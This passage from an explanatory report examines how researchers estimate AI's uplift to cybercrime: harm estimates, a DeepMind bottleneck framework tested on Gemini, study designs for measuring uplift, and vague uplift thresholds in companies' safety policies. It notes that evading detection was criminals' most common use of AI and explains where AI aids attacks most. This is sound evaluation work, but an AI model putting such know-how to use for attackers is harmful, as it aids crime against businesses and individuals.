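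About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and common malware. Anterola and colleagues think defenders' AI is most mature against these crimes. If that AI cancelled half of the added harm from them, the total would drop to $43.1 billion. The researchers' only firm conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm a year, even at the low end of the baseline. This seems fairly safe within their model, but it still depends on their guesses about how much AI helps.

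### Looking for the bottleneck

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, examines where AI could make the hardest part of an attack easier, rather than estimating total harm. It calls a stage that holds attackers up a bottleneck, and considers the time, effort and knowledge required, as well as how hard it is to repeat the attack against many targets.

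The bottleneck matters because an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 90%, 80% and 5%. The whole attack succeeds 3.6% of the time. If AI raises the 80% to 100%, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time, or 1.25 times as often. If AI instead raises the 5% to 25%, also a gain of 20 percentage points, the attack succeeds 18% of the time, or five times as often. An impressive test result on an easy step may therefore add little to the success rate of the whole attack.

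To choose realistic attacks, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to misuse AI that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, looked for the bottlenecks in each, and commissioned 50 new challenges to test them. They compared this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. By testing new models on an updated basket, researchers could track how the cost of an attack changes over time.

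The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack or help much with a serious one. Their method is still current, but that result is badly out of date because agents have since completed attacks on entire simulated networks. They also noted that existing tests neglected how attackers avoid detection. Anthropic's later count of banned accounts supports this concern, since it found that avoiding detection was the most common use of AI.

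This approach still needs some guesses, though fewer than a full estimate of harm. The 12,000 attempts show what people asked for but not what stopped them, so the researchers had to judge where the bottlenecks were. They also can't tell from a lower cost how many more attacks criminals will make. The attack stages they used don't include cashing out, so the method would miss a bottleneck there.

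### Replacing opinion with data

Several kinds of study could supply measurements for the formula. Each uses a different comparison group, and the comparison may be unfair for a different reason in each.

| Design | Comparison group | Main bias | Factors it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match provider logs to incidents | Similar incidents with no match | Attackers with no match may have used other AI | Attempts, loss per success |
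| Track criminals before and after a ban | Similar criminals who were not banned | Companies tend to ban people when they are most active | Attempts, chance of success |
| Track criminals before and after a model's release | The same criminals earlier | Other changes at the same time, including better defences | Attackers, attempts |
| Repeat trials with current agents and active defenders | People assigned by chance to work without AI | Volunteers and practice networks differ from criminals and companies | Chance of success |
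| Add a standard AI field to incident reports | Incidents where investigators looked for AI and found none | Investigators miss some AI use | Number of successful attacks, loss per success |

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. The database could mislead researchers if they treated every unmatched attack as an attack without AI. For example, if matched attacks cost victims $60,000 on average and unmatched attacks cost $50,000, the apparent ratio is 1.2. But if half of the unmatched attacks used an open-weight model that helped just as much, those also cost $60,000 on average, the attacks without AI cost $40,000, and the true ratio is 1.5. The comparison could instead overstate the uplift if the most skilled criminals adopt AI first. Logs of AI misuse would be especially useful for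 counting failed attempts, which victims often never notice or report.

When an AI company bans a criminal's account, researchers can compare the criminal's activity before and after the ban. Suppose a ransomware gang claims 20 victims in the month before a ban and 12 in the month after, while a similar gang that wasn't banned goes from 20 to 18. The banned gang would probably have claimed about 18 victims if it had kept its account, so the model's estimated uplift is 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5 times. But if the company noticed the gang because it was having an unusually busy month, the number of victims would have fallen anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the monthly average over a longer period before the ban. The gang may also have moved to another model, which would hide some of the uplift.

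Companies don't time model releases around how active one gang is, so using release dates avoids that problem. The weakness is that everyone, including defenders, gets the model at once. The comparison of losses before and after ChatGPT relies on a single release. Comparing many releases would be better, because an unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with all of them.

Trials have the fairest comparison group, and may become harder to do without. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers build AI into their work in ways nobody can see, data on attacks without AI will become scarce. Recruiting people and withholding AI from some of them may then be the only way to get a baseline. RAND's trial used chatbots and had no defenders, so a new one should give people agents and put somebody on the other side. It could also vary whether the defenders have AI, with results like these invented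 ones:

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Attackers without AI | Attackers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders without AI | 10% | 30% |
| Defenders with AI | 5% | 12% |

AI triples an attacker's chance of success against a company that doesn't use it, from 10% to 30%, and multiplies it by 2.4 against one that does, from 5% to 12%. If both sides adopt AI, the success rate rises from 10% to 12%, or 1.2 times what it was before. The 30% figure is the relevant one for a small firm without AI, while a government asking whether AI has made attacks more successful overall may care more about the change from 10% to 12%. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

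The last design, adding a field for AI's contribution to databases of software flaws, may be the easiest to start. Jackson and colleagues note that the common databases typically don't record this contribution even when other sources have confirmed it. A useful field would separate "looked for AI and found none" from "did not look". If 100 of 1,000 reports confirm AI use, 300 rule it out and 600 leave the field blank, AI's share could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The field should also record which stage of the attack involved AI and what the evidence was.

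### Uplift thresholds in company policies

AI companies already make decisions that depend on uplift. Their safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of 12 companies and found that most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining what counted as meaningful. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity.

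OpenAI was more specific than most in defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it did not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. The definition therefore covers both a one-in-1,000 chance of $200 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $200 million, and a one-in-ten chance of the same damage, which is an expected loss of $20 billion.

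The companies also disagree about what to measure. Anterola and colleagues compared three policies on hacking. Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, refers to uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds, from April 2025, describe what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Anthropic dropped its undecided hacking category in February 2026. As a result, GPT-5.5 triggered OpenAI's formal safeguards in April 2026, while Mythos Preview, which did better on AISI's simulated network, crossed no hacking threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic still withheld it from general release.

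A model's abilities are easier to test before release than its uplift, which also depends on who the attackers are and what else they can use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development if the model reaches "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI reached that conclusion within days from internal tests and expert assessments, without having to estimate what criminals would do. Later that month, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

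An ability threshold doesn't show how much harm the company is accepting. An uplift threshold could, but only with a number for the uplift, a comparison group and an estimate of how many people would use the model for crime. In the invented example at the start of this section, a success rate 1.25 times as high added $250,000 to the harm done by 100 criminals. The same ratio applied to $500 billion of cybercrime a year would add $125 billion.
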